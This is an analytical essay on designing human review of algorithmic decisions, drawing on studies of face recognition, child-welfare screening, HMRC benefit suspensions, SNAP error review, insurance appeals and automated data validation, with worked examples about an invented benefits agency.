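In face recognition, a better algorithm can leave harder mistakes for people to find. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) showed 801 untrained volunteers 12 pairs of photographs each. Nine of the pairs showed two different people whom a commercial algorithm had wrongly matched at one of several security settings. The volunteers made the same mistake on 8.5% of the pairs matched at the loosest setting and 21% of those matched at the strictest.

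The participants never saw the algorithm's verdict, so automation bias cannot explain their errors. A strict setting rejects all but the most similar faces, which people also find hard to tell apart. Reviewers will therefore miss a larger share of the remaining errors than their average failure rate suggests, even though the data are not faulty.

The strict setting is still much safer overall. In a million comparisons between different people, an algorithm with a false match rate of one in 1,000 makes 1,000 mistakes, and a reviewer who misses 8.5% of them leaves about 85. At a rate of one in 100,000, the algorithm makes ten mistakes, and a reviewer who misses 21% leaves about two. Comparing two arrangements therefore requires both the algorithm's false match rate and the reviewer's miss rate.

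### The dispute over discretion

De-Arteaga and colleagues concluded from Allegheny County that staff need the freedom to contradict a tool. Technical faults are always possible and every model makes mistakes, so an agency that automated the decision would pass all of these errors on to families. The 2022 reanalysis added that screeners using the tool produced a smaller racial gap than the tool would have produced alone. The screeners screened in 62% of reports involving Black children and 53% of the others. The tool alone would have screened in 66% and 51% at the same overall screen-in rate.

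Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, was much more pessimistic in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that call for human oversight and argued that people mostly cannot do what these policies ask of them. He argued that the policies also do harm, because they legitimise flawed tools by making them look supervised and let an agency blame a front-line employee for a mistake that began with the tool. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public decides whether to accept it.

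His experiments with Yiling Chen support the doubt about people's abilities. In one that Cheng and Chouldechova describe, online workers predicted the behaviour of criminal defendants with the help of a risk assessment. Their predictions were less accurate than the assessment's, and they were poor at judging the accuracy of both.

Defenders of discretion can reply that online workers lack the training and local knowledge of real decision-makers. De-Arteaga and colleagues also argue that people may behave differently when a real child could be at risk. The trial by Grimon and Mills best supports this reply because it involved professionals, real cases and an outcome measured in hospitals. They also estimate that workers with the tool did better than the tool would have done alone.

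Yet professional experience does not guarantee good overrides. The clinicians who followed the biased model were professionals too. Lee and colleagues cite Albright's study of bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges could override a recommendation based on a risk score. The judges were more likely to impose harsher conditions than recommended on Black defendants than on comparable white defendants.

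Part of the disagreement comes from treating two questions as one. The Allegheny evidence favours letting staff override a tool that an agency already uses, but Green has the stronger case on whether the presence of those staff is a good enough reason to adopt the tool. The Allegheny fault stayed in the live system until February 2019, two and a half years after the launch. Screeners made up for it in many individual cases, but they did not know about it and their decisions did not alert anyone to the broken queries, so the county could not have relied on them to find it.

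### What independent evidence explains

Independent evidence is the obvious candidate for explaining why the Allegheny screeners did well and others did badly. The studies fit that explanation poorly.

| Study | What reviewers had besides the output | When they saw the output | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | The call, and county records with the correct figures | After entering the details of the report | Far more investigations where a middling score was too low |
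| Jabbour and colleagues | Symptoms, test results and X-rays | While assessing the case | Accuracy fell by 11.3 points with a biased model |
| Dong and colleagues | The video | After giving their own scores | 44% of planted errors caught |
| Edakoth and colleagues | The same two photographs as the algorithm | Never | 79% to 91.5% of false matches caught |

The clinicians and teaching experts had independent evidence and still missed many errors, which shows that people who have such evidence may not use it. The face reviewers caught most of the algorithm's false matches even though they had only the data it had. The photographs were accurate and the algorithm had misjudged them, so a second look at the same data was enough. A second look at the bakery worker's tax record would not have revealed the error.

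Evidence also differs in how plainly it contradicts the model. A letter confirming someone's last day at work takes a minute to read and is hard to dispute. An X-ray needs interpretation, and the clinicians made the wrong assessment about a quarter of the time even without AI. The Allegheny records were probably more like the letter, since a screener could see earlier investigations that the model had counted as zero.

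The order of events may also matter. The Allegheny screeners dealt with the call before the score appeared, and the teaching experts had already committed to their own scores, but the clinicians worked with the prediction in view. Fogliato and colleagues note that experiments with having people form a view first have had mixed results. The studies in the table also differ in too many other ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of order.

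The effect of time pressure is even harder to assess. An Allegheny screener spent 25 to 35 minutes on a call and its report, and the teams in Douglas County averaged 12 minutes per case. Both are long compared with the time available in a campaign that strikes 1,000 targets in a day. De-Arteaga and colleagues review earlier research that links time pressure and complex tasks to over-reliance on machines. But none of these studies varied the workload, so they don't show whether the screeners would have done as well with twice as many calls.

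In Allegheny County, the signs of automation bias appeared where a screener needed a supervisor's approval to disagree with the tool. Asking for approval takes effort and may be embarrassing, which could explain the pattern. The mandatory label may also have been persuasive in itself, and because the label and the approval rule always came together, the data cannot separate their effects. In one Douglas County meeting, caseworkers worried that a supervisor might reverse their decision "because of the score", which suggests that caseworkers can have less discretion in practice than they have formally.

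The largest gap in this evidence concerns rare errors. People tend to miss what they are looking for more often when it seldom appears. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people looked for a target object in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

The experiments on AI review had a much higher proportion of errors than most reviewers encounter. Nine of the 12 face pairs were false matches, and the researchers altered 34 of the 120 scores for the teaching videos. Edakoth and colleagues acknowledge that their mix may have made volunteers more likely to answer "different people". At a border gate, where nearly everyone is who they claim to be, reviewers could easily become more likely to answer "same person". The same caution applies to routine tests with seeded errors and to anyone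 supervising an agent that is nearly always right.

The Allegheny screeners may have been partly protected from this problem because their task was to decide what to do about a family, not to look for errors in the tool. They would have read the same records whether wrong scores were common or rare. An official whose only task is to confirm a flag has less reason to open the other documents after a hundred correct flags in a row. This is a plausible explanation for why the hotline did better, but none of the studies tested it.

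In a direct test, researchers would give reviewers the same wrong output with and without a separate source of evidence, and vary how often errors occur and how much time reviewers have for each case. They could use invented benefit claims, put the bakery's letter in half of the files with an out-of-date tax record, leave it out of the rest, and count how many officials in each group continue the payments.

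## Choosing where people should check

Suppose the invented benefits agency can fund another 250 hours of human checking per 100,000 claims. It could give officials more time with each flagged file, phone claimants, audit the tax office's records or recheck old labels. No single choice is best for every fault, because a mistake that is obvious at one step can be invisible at the next. The agency can choose more easily by following one suspected fault at a time, such as an out-of-date employment record, through the pipeline.

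### Five questions for each step

Whoever designs the review can ask the same questions at every step:

1. Is the error visible here? Someone who reads a column's definition can see that it holds weekly pay, but an official who sees only "£400" cannot.
2. Does the person checking have independent evidence?
3. How many decisions does one correction protect?
4. Can the organisation still stop the action?
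5. What does the check cost, in staff time and in delay or effort for the person affected?

More hours of checking at a step will achieve very little if the data is wrong and the checker can neither see the fault nor compare the data with anything else. But if the model has misread accurate data, a second look at the same data can be enough, as it was for the volunteers who compared faces. For the remaining steps, the agency can estimate how many wrong decisions each check would prevent per hour.

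In the bakery worker's case, clearing the tax office's backlog would protect everyone with a waiting record, at every agency that uses the data, while asking the claimant would correct only her own record. But the benefits agency does not run the tax office, so asking claimants is the check it could start this month.

The British child benefit case shows how much a check's usefulness depends on whether the action can still be stopped. According to *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, HMRC had planned to use experienced compliance staff but had to use temporary staff instead. It judged the payroll check too complicated for them to do at the start of an enquiry, so it moved the check to the end, after payments had stopped. Staff still made each decision to suspend payments, but they made it before the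 payroll check.

When HMRC ran a simplified payroll check on the suspended cases that autumn, it reinstated 5,327 payments, 22% of the 23,794 it had stopped. An earlier check could have kept many of those families from losing income. HMRC eventually confirmed that 59% of the suspended claimants were eligible. By then it was accepting confirmation by phone without documents, so some of those confirmations may be wrong.

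### What each place can reveal

| Place for human review | Faults a person can find there | Faults likely to stay hidden | What one correction protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data definition and collection | Wrong units, missing groups, slow updates, faulty joins | One person's unusual circumstances | Every later decision that uses the data |
| Labels | Wrong or inconsistent answers in training examples | Mistakes that labellers and checkers share; faults in live data | Later models trained on those labels |
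| Release of a dataset or model | Poor results for some groups, a badly chosen threshold | Faults that also affect the test data; faults that begin later | Every decision until the next release |
| Individual outputs | Errors that the file or outside evidence contradicts | Faults in data the reviewer also relies on; cases that never reach review | Usually one decision |
| Appeals | Whatever the affected person knows and can prove | Errors that nobody appeals, including those in the person's favour | One decision, or many if someone traces the cause |

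Reviewing how an organisation defines and collects its data takes little work for the number of people it protects. In Michigan, someone who understood payroll could have read the rule that spread quarterly wages evenly across the weeks of the quarter and seen the problem within minutes. A reviewer of individual fraud findings would have had to discover the same problem again in each file.

Comparing every source record with its copy is often inefficient. Clinical trial monitors used to visit each site and check all the patient source data by hand. *Does Central Statistical Monitoring Improve Data Quality?* describes how international guidance changed in 2016 to encourage trial teams to look for problems centrally, across all sites, and fix them before they affected later data. *Generating evidence on a risk-based monitoring approach in the academic setting* reports an emerging consensus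 that checking every record is inefficient. The monitors in that study feared that their limited site visits missed systematic errors, and the paper also recommends central checks. A mistake that one hospital makes consistently is easier to notice when its data are compared with other hospitals' data.

Waiting for bad results and then tracing their cause is unreliable in a long pipeline. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, proves that the information a final result gives about an early step shrinks exponentially with the number of steps in between. A chip factory with 50 steps that tests 10,000 finished wafers needs at least one checkpoint along the way if each step preserves at most 85% of the signal from the one before, but at 90% the final test is enough. Checkpoints should be evenly spaced if every step loses the same amount, and closer together where the loss is faster. Emadi's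 model assumes that the final test correctly separates good products from bad. A benefits agency has fewer steps but no such test, because it counts an unappealed mistake as a success.

Labels need a rule for dividing up limited checking time. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) starts from a classical result in which each task gets human labels in proportion to

√(importance × AI unreliability ÷ cost per label)

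If one task is nine times as important as another and otherwise the same, it gets three times as many labels. The paper's method estimates how unreliable the AI is as the labels come in. It averages labellers' answers to account for random disagreement, but averaging does not remove a misunderstanding they share.

Some teams let an AI judge decide which labels people should recheck first. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026), which corrects two datasets of logic formulas, leaves the labels that the judge accepted until last. On average, 93% of these labels were right in one version of the procedure and 84% in the other. This order is sensible, but if a team runs out of time before rechecking the accepted labels, the 7% or 16% that are wrong stay in the dataset.

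Before releasing a model, reviewers can compare its results across groups and inspect the cases it gets wrong. Agreement between models does not prove that their answers are correct. In *Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026), eight set-ups of GPT-4o, a language model since overtaken by newer ones, sorted 1,200 parliamentary questions into topics. For 191 questions, all eight chose the same topic but human coders had chosen a different one. Keeping only the questions on which the set-ups agreed raised one set-up's measured accuracy from 69.6% to 79.0%, although none of its answers had changed. A release reviewer who saw only the second figure would have approved a system that was less accurate than it appeared.

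Individual review is usually the last chance before a decision takes effect to consider something the designers did not foresee. For example, the bakery might have paid the woman for unused holiday a month after she left. The tax record would then correctly show a payment even though she no longer had a job, and no audit of the tax data would explain why.

Appeals can bring in evidence that nobody in the organisation holds, but most people do not appeal. American health insurers often require approval before a treatment. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, by the health-policy research organisation KFF, examines these decisions in private plans within Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people. Only 11.5% of refusals were appealed, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of those. Out of every 1,000 refusals,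 about 93 were at least partly reversed on appeal and 885 were never appealed. If one in ten of those 885 was wrong, they would contain nearly as many errors as the appeals corrected.

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gives 2025 reversal rates of 67% for the largest Medicare Advantage insurers, 47% for Medicaid managed care and 43% for the federal insurance marketplace. These rates do not measure how often the original decisions were wrong. Some reversals may only mean that the first request lacked a document, and people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. Appeals can still help locate upstream faults if someone records why each decision changed. KFF notes that insurers do not have to publish those reasons, or even the number of appeals.

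### Spending another 250 hours

In the 100,000-claim example, officials spend 500 hours on 5,000 flags, or six minutes on each, and leave 1,014 wrong decisions. With another 250 hours, they could spend nine minutes on each flag. Suppose they then catch 80% of visible errors instead of 70%, but no more of the out-of-date records, because the file contains no sign of them.

The agency could instead use the hours to confirm old records with claimants before stopping any payments. Suppose 1,500 flags are based on records that nobody has confirmed recently, including all 800 wrong flags caused by out-of-date records. At ten minutes each, staff can check all 1,500. If they catch 90% of the 800 errors, 80 remain, and the ordinary review then catches 10% of those.

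| Use of the extra 250 hours | Visible errors left | Record errors left | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 294 | 720 | 1,014 |
| More time on the same files | 196 | 720 | 916 |
| Confirming old records with claimants | 294 | 72 | 366 |

More time on the files prevents 98 wrong decisions, and contacting claimants prevents 648. The figures are invented, so it matters how far they could change before the answer did. If r is the share of record errors that ordinary review already catches, confirming records is the better choice as long as

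0.9 × 800 × (1 − r) > 98

This holds until r reaches about 86%. An agency might reach that level if its officials already phoned most employers. With r at 10%, confirmation would still be the better choice if it caught only 14% of the record errors, so many calls could go unanswered.

The figure of 366 also depends on staff knowing which records are old. If the tax office's transfer left out the date of last confirmation, staff would have to choose 1,500 flags at random. They would reach about 240 of the 800 errors, leaving about 820 wrong decisions, which is still better than 916 but loses most of the benefit.

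Ten minutes may be too little if the agency needs proof. A claimant who is hiding a wage can deny it on the phone, so staff may have to ask for a final payslip or ring the employer. The agency should also count the time of claimants whose records turn out to be right. Contacting all 100,000 claimants before running the model would take almost 17,000 hours, mostly to confirm correct records. Calling only the claimants the model flags keeps the work manageable.

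*Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) models a similar choice in a workflow with three steps, all of which must be right. A review helps immediately only if the AI has made an error and the specialist corrects it. If the AI errs 20% of the time at one step and specialists there correct 10% of its errors, a review has a 2% chance of correcting an error. At a step with a 5% error rate and an 80% correction rate, the chance is 4%. So the step with the most errors is not always the best place for a reviewer. The paper also accounts for what specialists and the AI learn from each review, which can justify a different choice in the long run.

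Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out when checking is worth the time at all. If the average time to find an error is κ, an error that escapes costs c and one found in time costs R to repair, all in minutes, then checking pays when the error rate is above

κ ÷ (c − R)

If an error takes five minutes to find and ten to repair, and causes 600 minutes of damage if it escapes, the threshold error rate is about 0.85%. In Lijo's model, a more accurate AI mostly saves checking time until its error rate falls below the threshold, while making errors quicker to find means fewer escape. The formula assumes that anyone who keeps looking will eventually find the error, but an official could read the bakery worker's file all day without finding the error in it.

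Reviewers also need to know roughly how often the system is wrong. Lijo ran a small experiment in which an AI reviewer checked company figures in drafts written by another AI. Given the true error rate, the reviewer let no wrong figures through. Given a rate ten times too low, it checked less and missed a wrong figure in 22.5% of the drafts. People may respond differently, but an agency that tells its officials "the model is nearly always right" should expect them to look less closely.

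### How many source records to audit

Confirming records one at a time does not repair the tax office's backlog. To discover such a fault at the source, the agency can audit a random sample of records. If a share p of all records is faulty, the chance that a sample of n contains at least one faulty record is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a fault affects 2% of records, a sample of 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one faulty record. If it affects 0.1%, the agency would need to sample about 3,000 records for the same chance, and a sample of 150 would have only a 14% chance. Dividing 3 by the fault rate gives the approximate sample size needed for a 95% chance, a rule Lijo takes from Hanley and Lippman-Hand. At ten minutes per record, checking 150 records takes 25 hours and checking 3,000 takes 500 hours, as much time as the officials spend on all their flags.

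The auditor has to compare each record with something outside the tax data, such as the employer's payroll, because the agency's copy would match the tax office's original in all 150 cases. If the auditor recognises only half of the faulty records, the sample has to be about twice as large.

Auditing flags can be quicker. Out-of-date records cause 16% of the flags in the example (800 of 5,000), so independent checks on 18 random flags would have a 95% chance of including at least one such flag. But this audit misses people whom the model wrongly left unflagged, and it can begin only after the model is running.

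If none of the 150 sampled records has the fault, the agency can be reasonably confident that fewer than about 2% of all records have it, but that could still mean almost 2,000 claimants. Rare faults tend to cluster. If the agency suspects that small catering firms' notices are slow to arrive, checking 150 records from those firms will reveal far more than checking another 150 from everyone. When the audit finds a wrong record, someone has to check which other records share its cause, since correcting only the sampled one helps a single claimant.

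### Review capacity and routing

Even a well-placed review fails if too many cases arrive. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, states the limit as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs, L is the time each review needs and C is the reviewers' available time. The benefits agency's 5,000 flags, at six minutes each, take all 500 hours its officials have. If flags rose to 7,500 and the agency hired no one else, officials would have four minutes for each.

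Naito argues that hiring cannot keep up for long where workload grows by a constant percentage. At 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers offsets 2.6 years of growth. Naito's model assumes its growth rates and concerns places such as patent offices, where anyone with an AI system can submit more work. An agency that chooses its own flagging threshold has more control over its workload, though fewer flags will also leave more misreporting undetected. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load per reviewer and slowing the system, pausing less important work or adding staff when the load exceeds it. Automatic rules can handle low-risk actions that are easy to reverse, which leaves reviewers more time for other actions.

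Routing rules decide which cases a reviewer sees. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule that refers a case when the expected cost of an AI error is greater than the combined cost of the review and the delay it causes in the queue. For example, if a wrong answer costs £200 and the AI is right 90% of the time, the expected cost of accepting its answer is £20. A £12 review is worthwhile if it causes £5 of delay, for a total of £17, but not if a longer queue raises the cost of the delay to £10, for a total of £22.

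The system can learn how reliable the AI is only from the cases it refers, because nobody checks the answers it accepts. After a few lucky early results, it could stop referring a type of case and never detect the mistake. The method by Saketos and colleagues therefore assumes the AI is unreliable until there is enough evidence otherwise. It worked well on mathematics and medical exam questions, but it treats every expert answer as correct. In the benefits agency, officials would confirm flags based on out-of-date records, and the system would learn that such flags are reliable.

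Confidence scores can also make the workload unpredictable. Yorke referred any answer with a score below 0.99 for review in all eight set-ups. This flagged 0.9% of answers in one set-up and 41.0% in another, even though their accuracy differed by no more than about two percentage points. Yorke did not test how well people would have reviewed the flagged answers. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 points. People had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's to reach the same 76% reliability. An organisation that chooses a model by accuracy alone may therefore have far more review work than it planned for.

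Another approach assigns spare reviewers to borderline cases. *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking* (2026) proposes this for academic conferences, where an extra review is most likely to change the outcome for a borderline paper. This makes sense when the main problem is honest disagreement, but a wrong tax record can give a claimant a very high fraud score, far from the borderline. Whenever a model's own output determines which cases are reviewed, reviewers also need to check some randomly chosen cases against independent evidence.

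### The SNAP simulation

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) is the most detailed recent comparison of review strategies for benefits. It covers the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income American households buy food. From October 2027, states will have to cover part of the cost of benefits if their overpayments and underpayments reach 6% of benefits. The paper uses federal audit data to simulate how states could get below that level by having experienced staff check cases before paying.

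In risk-based review, a statistical model ranks cases by their chance of containing an error, and staff search the riskiest cases for mistakes. In AI-based review, a language model reads every file and flags specific discrepancies, such as wages that do not match a payslip. In the combined strategy, staff check all the flags first, starting with the riskiest cases, and then search cases without flags.

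| Assumption | Searching a case | Checking an AI flag |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 10 minutes for each category, such as earned income | 5 minutes |
| Chance that staff correct the error | 50% | 80% |
| Errors within reach | Any error in the category | Only errors with some trace in the file, of which the AI flags 80% |
| False alarms | Many cases contain no error | 20% of flags |

Of the 27 jurisdictions that started at 6% or above, the combined strategy brought 26 below 6%, risk-based review 25 and AI-based review 19. Where both the combined strategy and risk-based review succeeded, risk-based review typically cost about seven times as much. California could get below 6% quickly with AI flags alone, but Massachusetts could not because too many of its errors were of kinds the AI was assumed unable to detect, such as income from a job the applicant never mentioned.

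The study did not test a real AI system, so the result depends on the assumed rates. The ranking was robust when Chohlas-Wood varied them one at a time. The cost ratio fell from about seven to 2.8 when searches succeeded 80% of the time, and to 4.2 when flags took ten minutes to check. Even if the risk model identified exactly the cases that contained errors, risk-based review still cost three times as much, because staff had to find the error within each case. The costs exclude building and integrating the AI system.

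The assumption most open to doubt is that a ten-minute search gives staff a 50% chance of correcting even unreported income. They could hardly do that without independent evidence, such as a call to an employer. If the chance is lower than 50% for hidden errors, some states may not reach the target with any of the three strategies.

The official error rate also leaves out some mistakes very similar to the bakery worker's. If an error comes from an incorrect federal computer match that the agency did not have to verify, auditors record it but do not count it in the rate. A state that placed its reviewers purely to avoid the new charge would have little reason to look for these errors.

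### When early review lacks context and final review comes too late

Checks at either end of the pipeline are open to objection. Someone auditing tax records has never heard of the bakery worker, and by the time an official opens her file, the wrong record has already produced a score and a flag. Emadi accepts part of this criticism because some parts of a product can be tested only after assembly. Both objections are fair, but they mostly concern different faults, and there is usually some time between a flag and its consequences.

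HMRC's second attempt, which began in March 2026, had checks at both the start and the end of the process. Before contacting anyone, HMRC removed Northern Ireland claimants who had travelled to Ireland and cases where the child was born after the supposed departure. It also added ferry and Channel Tunnel records to the flight data. These changes, like the restored payroll check, dealt with faults that affected whole groups. Parents then had a month to reply, so one who had cancelled a trip could explain before losing any money. According to the National Audit Office, HMRC started with only 50 new cases a week and had staff check the quality of every one.

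The month's wait means that HMRC pays about £117 more to a one-child family that has left, at £27.05 a week for a first child, and may have to reclaim it. That seems a small cost compared with stopping payments to a family that never moved, especially when more than half of the claimants suspended in the first round proved eligible.

An organisation can act first and check later when a mistake is easy to undo. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) weighs the burden of confirming each step against the effort of recovering from errors to decide when to check an AI agent's work. A missile strike cannot be undone, so a commander with an old target record needs a new image before approving the strike, even if that delays the attack.

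Emergencies are harder because waiting can also do serious harm. A doctor cannot ask an unconscious patient whether their allergy list is current, so the hospital has to check it earlier, at a routine appointment.

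## Automated data checks and what to show the reviewer

No hospital or benefits agency has enough staff to confirm every record by hand. Many rely on data validation, which automatically tests properties such as the range, completeness and age of data before a model uses it. These tests cost little per record and can find faults that a person reading one file at a time would miss. But most check only whether a value looks normal, and the bakery worker's tax record looked normal.

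### What each test misses

The table lists the main tests in roughly the order that data meets them.

| Test | Example at the benefits agency | A fault that still passes | The bakery worker's tax record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format and range | The wage is a number and not negative | Weekly pay in a monthly column | Passes |
| Missing values | Every record names an employer | A zero or placeholder in place of a blank | Passes |
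| Agreement between sources | The tax record matches the claim | The same error copied into both | Fails, but the agency blames the claim |
| Age limit | Someone confirmed the wage recently | A new mistake, or a very recent change | Fails only if it is old enough and the transfer includes the date |
| Shift in distribution | The share of zero wages is close to last month's | A single wrong record, or a long-standing fault | Passes |
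| Live against training inputs | Wages cover the same period in both | A fault present in both | Passes |

Format and range tests can show that a value is allowed, but not that it is correct. *Automating Large-Scale Data Quality Verification* (Schelter, Lange and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a red product that a catalogue lists as blue. Blue is a valid colour, so the entry passes, and someone has to compare it with the product to find the mistake. A range test also cannot supply a missing unit, and *Data Smells in Public Datasets* (Shome, Cruz and van Deursen, 2021) found unknown units in nine of the 25 popular datasets it examined.

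Blank fields are easy to count, and Shome and colleagues found missing values in 11 of the datasets. Placeholders are harder to count. *Data Quality Rule Generation with LLMs* (Glock, Wöß and colleagues, 2026) describes "disguised" missing values, such as a street called "Unknown" or a birth date of 1 January 1900. A test for blanks accepts both of these, as well as the zero left by a failed join.

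The bakery worker's record clearly fails only one of these tests, the comparison of sources. The record didn't match her claim, so one of the two was wrong, but the mismatch alone couldn't show which. The agency treated it as evidence against her, and nobody recognised that the fraud flag was, in effect, a failed data test.

An age limit for data should depend on how quickly the recorded fact changes. A date of birth needs no limit. But if 2% of workers leave their jobs each month and nothing updates their records, about 11% of the employment records will be wrong after six months and 22% after a year. To keep the share below 5%, the agency would have to reconfirm employment about every two and a half months. It would also have to measure a record's age from the last confirmation, because a nightly transfer can put a new date on an old entry. Even then, the check would miss someone who lost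 her job the week after her employer's last report.

Tests for a shift in distribution, often called drift detection, compare a batch of data with earlier batches. They can reveal that the share of zeros jumped overnight, but they don't help find one wrong record among 100,000 or a tax backlog that has stayed the same length for years. Real events, such as the closure of a large employer, also trigger them.

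Comparing live inputs with training inputs can catch weekly pay that arrives in a monthly column. It can also reveal that training data came from the wrong population, if the records contain the detail that differs. Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar (2022), in *DC-Check*, describe how researchers early in the Covid-19 pandemic trained models on scans from Covid patients and, for comparison, a widely used set of other chest scans. Many did not realise that the comparison scans came from children, so their models learned to tell adults from children. Each scan was genuine, so checks on individual records would not have caught the problem, but a record of the patients' ages would have revealed it.

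### How organisations set and update the rules

Much of the current practice goes back to two systems from large technology companies. Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues at Google argued in *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (2019) that data deserves the same care as the algorithm, because input errors can cancel out any gain from a better algorithm. Their approach infers a schema from the training data. The schema lists what each column should contain, including its type, whether it may be blank and loose limits on its values.

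At Amazon, Schelter and colleagues built a system that lets engineers write "unit tests" for data, named after the tests programmers write for code. In their example, which uses viewing logs from a video service, each viewing must end after it starts, and the logs cannot contain more titles than the service offers. The system also compares the size of each new batch with past batches. It issues a warning if the size is more than three standard deviations from the average and an error if it is more than four.

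The Amazon system can also suggest rules from a sample. If a column has no blanks, it suggests forbidding them, and if a column has only a few distinct values, it suggests allowing only those. Schelter and colleagues leave the choice to a person because a pattern in the sample may not hold for future data. For example, a benefits agency that accepted every suggestion might reject all claims for a benefit introduced the following year. A person also needs to look for faults in the sample itself, because if 2% of the sampled tax records are out of date, the system will treat that as normal.

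Rules of this kind were not enough at Meta. *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) reports that many data faults still affected the company's models, although their pipelines checked every record against a schema. A dataset could have tens of thousands of input columns, and engineers could not keep writing limits for all of them as the data changed and colleagues left. They eventually abandoned an earlier tool because they had to tune its alert thresholds by hand.

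The newer method summarises each day's data and compares the summary with those of many individual days. A simpler tool that compares Monday with Sunday may raise an alarm every week, because people behave differently at weekends. The newer method also groups columns that tend to move together, so that one fault does not set off dozens of alerts. With the thresholds set to catch 90% of the faulty days, the share of its alerts that were real was on average 2.1 times that of an earlier method.

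Shankar and colleagues count a day's data as corrupted only if a model retrained on it performs worse. This definition makes sense for a company that wants to keep its models accurate, and it avoids wasted repairs. *Data Collection and Quality Challenges in Deep Learning* (Whang, Roh and colleagues, 2021) cites studies in which fixing well-defined errors did not necessarily improve a model's accuracy. But the definition suits a benefits agency less well, because an error in one woman's recorded wage will not change a model's average performance.

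Rules also need updating when they miss an error. Glock and colleagues, working with the Austrian Post, automated much of this step. Suppose a clerk confuses the towns of Lienz and Linz, no rule catches the mistake and a delivery fails. A language model receives the faulty record and writes new rules in the format of the company's validation tool. Automatic filters then discard any rule that does not run, misses the original error or duplicates another rule. The validation tool does the daily checking, so customers' data does not have to pass through a language model for every check.

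On five test datasets, most of them with artificial errors, the rules had an average F1 score of 0.66, on the same 0-to-1 scale as before. They did best on values with unwanted extra text (0.87) and worst on contradictions between fields (0.40), the error type closest to the benefits case. Rules for contradictions are hard to write because valid combinations can be complicated. For example, one Austrian postcode covers nine municipalities, and Vienna has 23 postcodes.

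When Glock and colleagues kept only rules that raised no false alarms, they caught at least half of the faulty records in four of the five datasets. In the fifth, a tax dataset, allowing six false alarms raised the share caught by about 70 percentage points, to almost 100%. For flight data, relaxing the limit on false alarms added only nine points and produced far more of them. An organisation therefore has to measure this trade-off on its own data before choosing a threshold.

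The method can only learn from errors that someone notices. For the benefits agency, successful appeals are probably the best source of new rules.

### Alert overload

Suppose the agency runs 1,000 tests a day, and each has a 1% chance of raising an alarm when nothing is wrong. It can expect

1,000 × 0.01 = 10 false alarms a day

If a team gets ten false alarms a day and each takes 20 minutes to investigate, they use up more than three hours of someone's day. If the data develops one real fault a week and a test catches it, the team will receive about 70 false alarms for every real one. Staff can reasonably guess that any given alert is false, but if they start ignoring alerts, they will eventually miss a real fault.

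Stricter thresholds greatly reduce false alarms. If the measurements follow a normal distribution and the system runs 1,000 tests a day, a threshold of three standard deviations gives about 2.7 false alarms a day, and a threshold of four gives about one every 16 days. Real data has weekends, holidays and trends, so actual rates are usually higher. A stricter threshold also misses more small faults. Schelter's two levels are a good compromise if the warnings go into a daily summary and only the errors interrupt someone.

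Related tests tend to fail together, so a team that still averages ten alarms a day may have a quiet week and then 60 alarms in one morning. Grouping related alarms makes this manageable as long as each alert still identifies what broke. Engineers at Meta needed to know which column to check, and Shankar and colleagues point out that a message such as "Cluster No. 12 drifted" would not have told them.

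Software can also revise the rules that produce the most unhelpful alerts. *AlertGuardian* (2026) describes a system for cloud computing in which language models adjust these rules, for example by raising a processor-load threshold from 40% to 60%. The system tests each revised rule on historical data and requires it to preserve every critical alert. A benefits agency could copy this test, but it protects only against types of fault already recognised as critical. The agency also cannot assume that its current false-alarm rate will last. *A Unified AI System For Data Quality Control and DataOps Management* (2025), which combines fixed rules, statistics and AI for regulated industries, offers no formal guarantee on false alerts once the data starts to drift.

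Every alert needs an owner who can act on it. The benefits agency's data team cannot clear the tax office's backlog, but it can phone a named contact there and tell officials which flags to hold in the meantime. If the alert goes to a shared inbox, everyone may assume someone else is handling it.

### Which suspect values to check first

Tests on benefits data have to rely on rough rules about what is plausible. Physics offers much stricter rules, so a recent materials-science project gives a good idea of how far automatic checks can go. In *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value*, Manoj, Aiyer and colleagues (2026) built a database of how strongly different crystals alter light under an applied voltage. They used a language model, GPT-4o, to extract the measurements from published papers, then tested the values in five layers, starting with the checks that took the least work to run.

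| Layer | What it checks | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Form and source | Labels, units, required details, and whether the value appears in the source text | Well-formed wrong numbers |
| Physics | Physical limits, crystal symmetry, and equations that link several values | Errors smaller than the measurement uncertainty |
| Agreement between papers | Distance from the median of at least three reports | Copied errors that outnumber correct values; values reported only once or twice |
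| Model audit | Distance from the prediction of a model trained without that value | The difference between a mistake and a real exception |
| Human review | The remaining suspects, compared with the source | Whatever staff have no time to check |

To decide what people should review first, Manoj and colleagues combine the physics, agreement and model scores into one suspicion score. Each measures how far a value lies from what the test expects, in units of normal variation. They divide each score by the threshold at which that test raises a flag, and take the largest result:

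S = max(physics ÷ 3, agreement ÷ 3.5, model ÷ 3.5)

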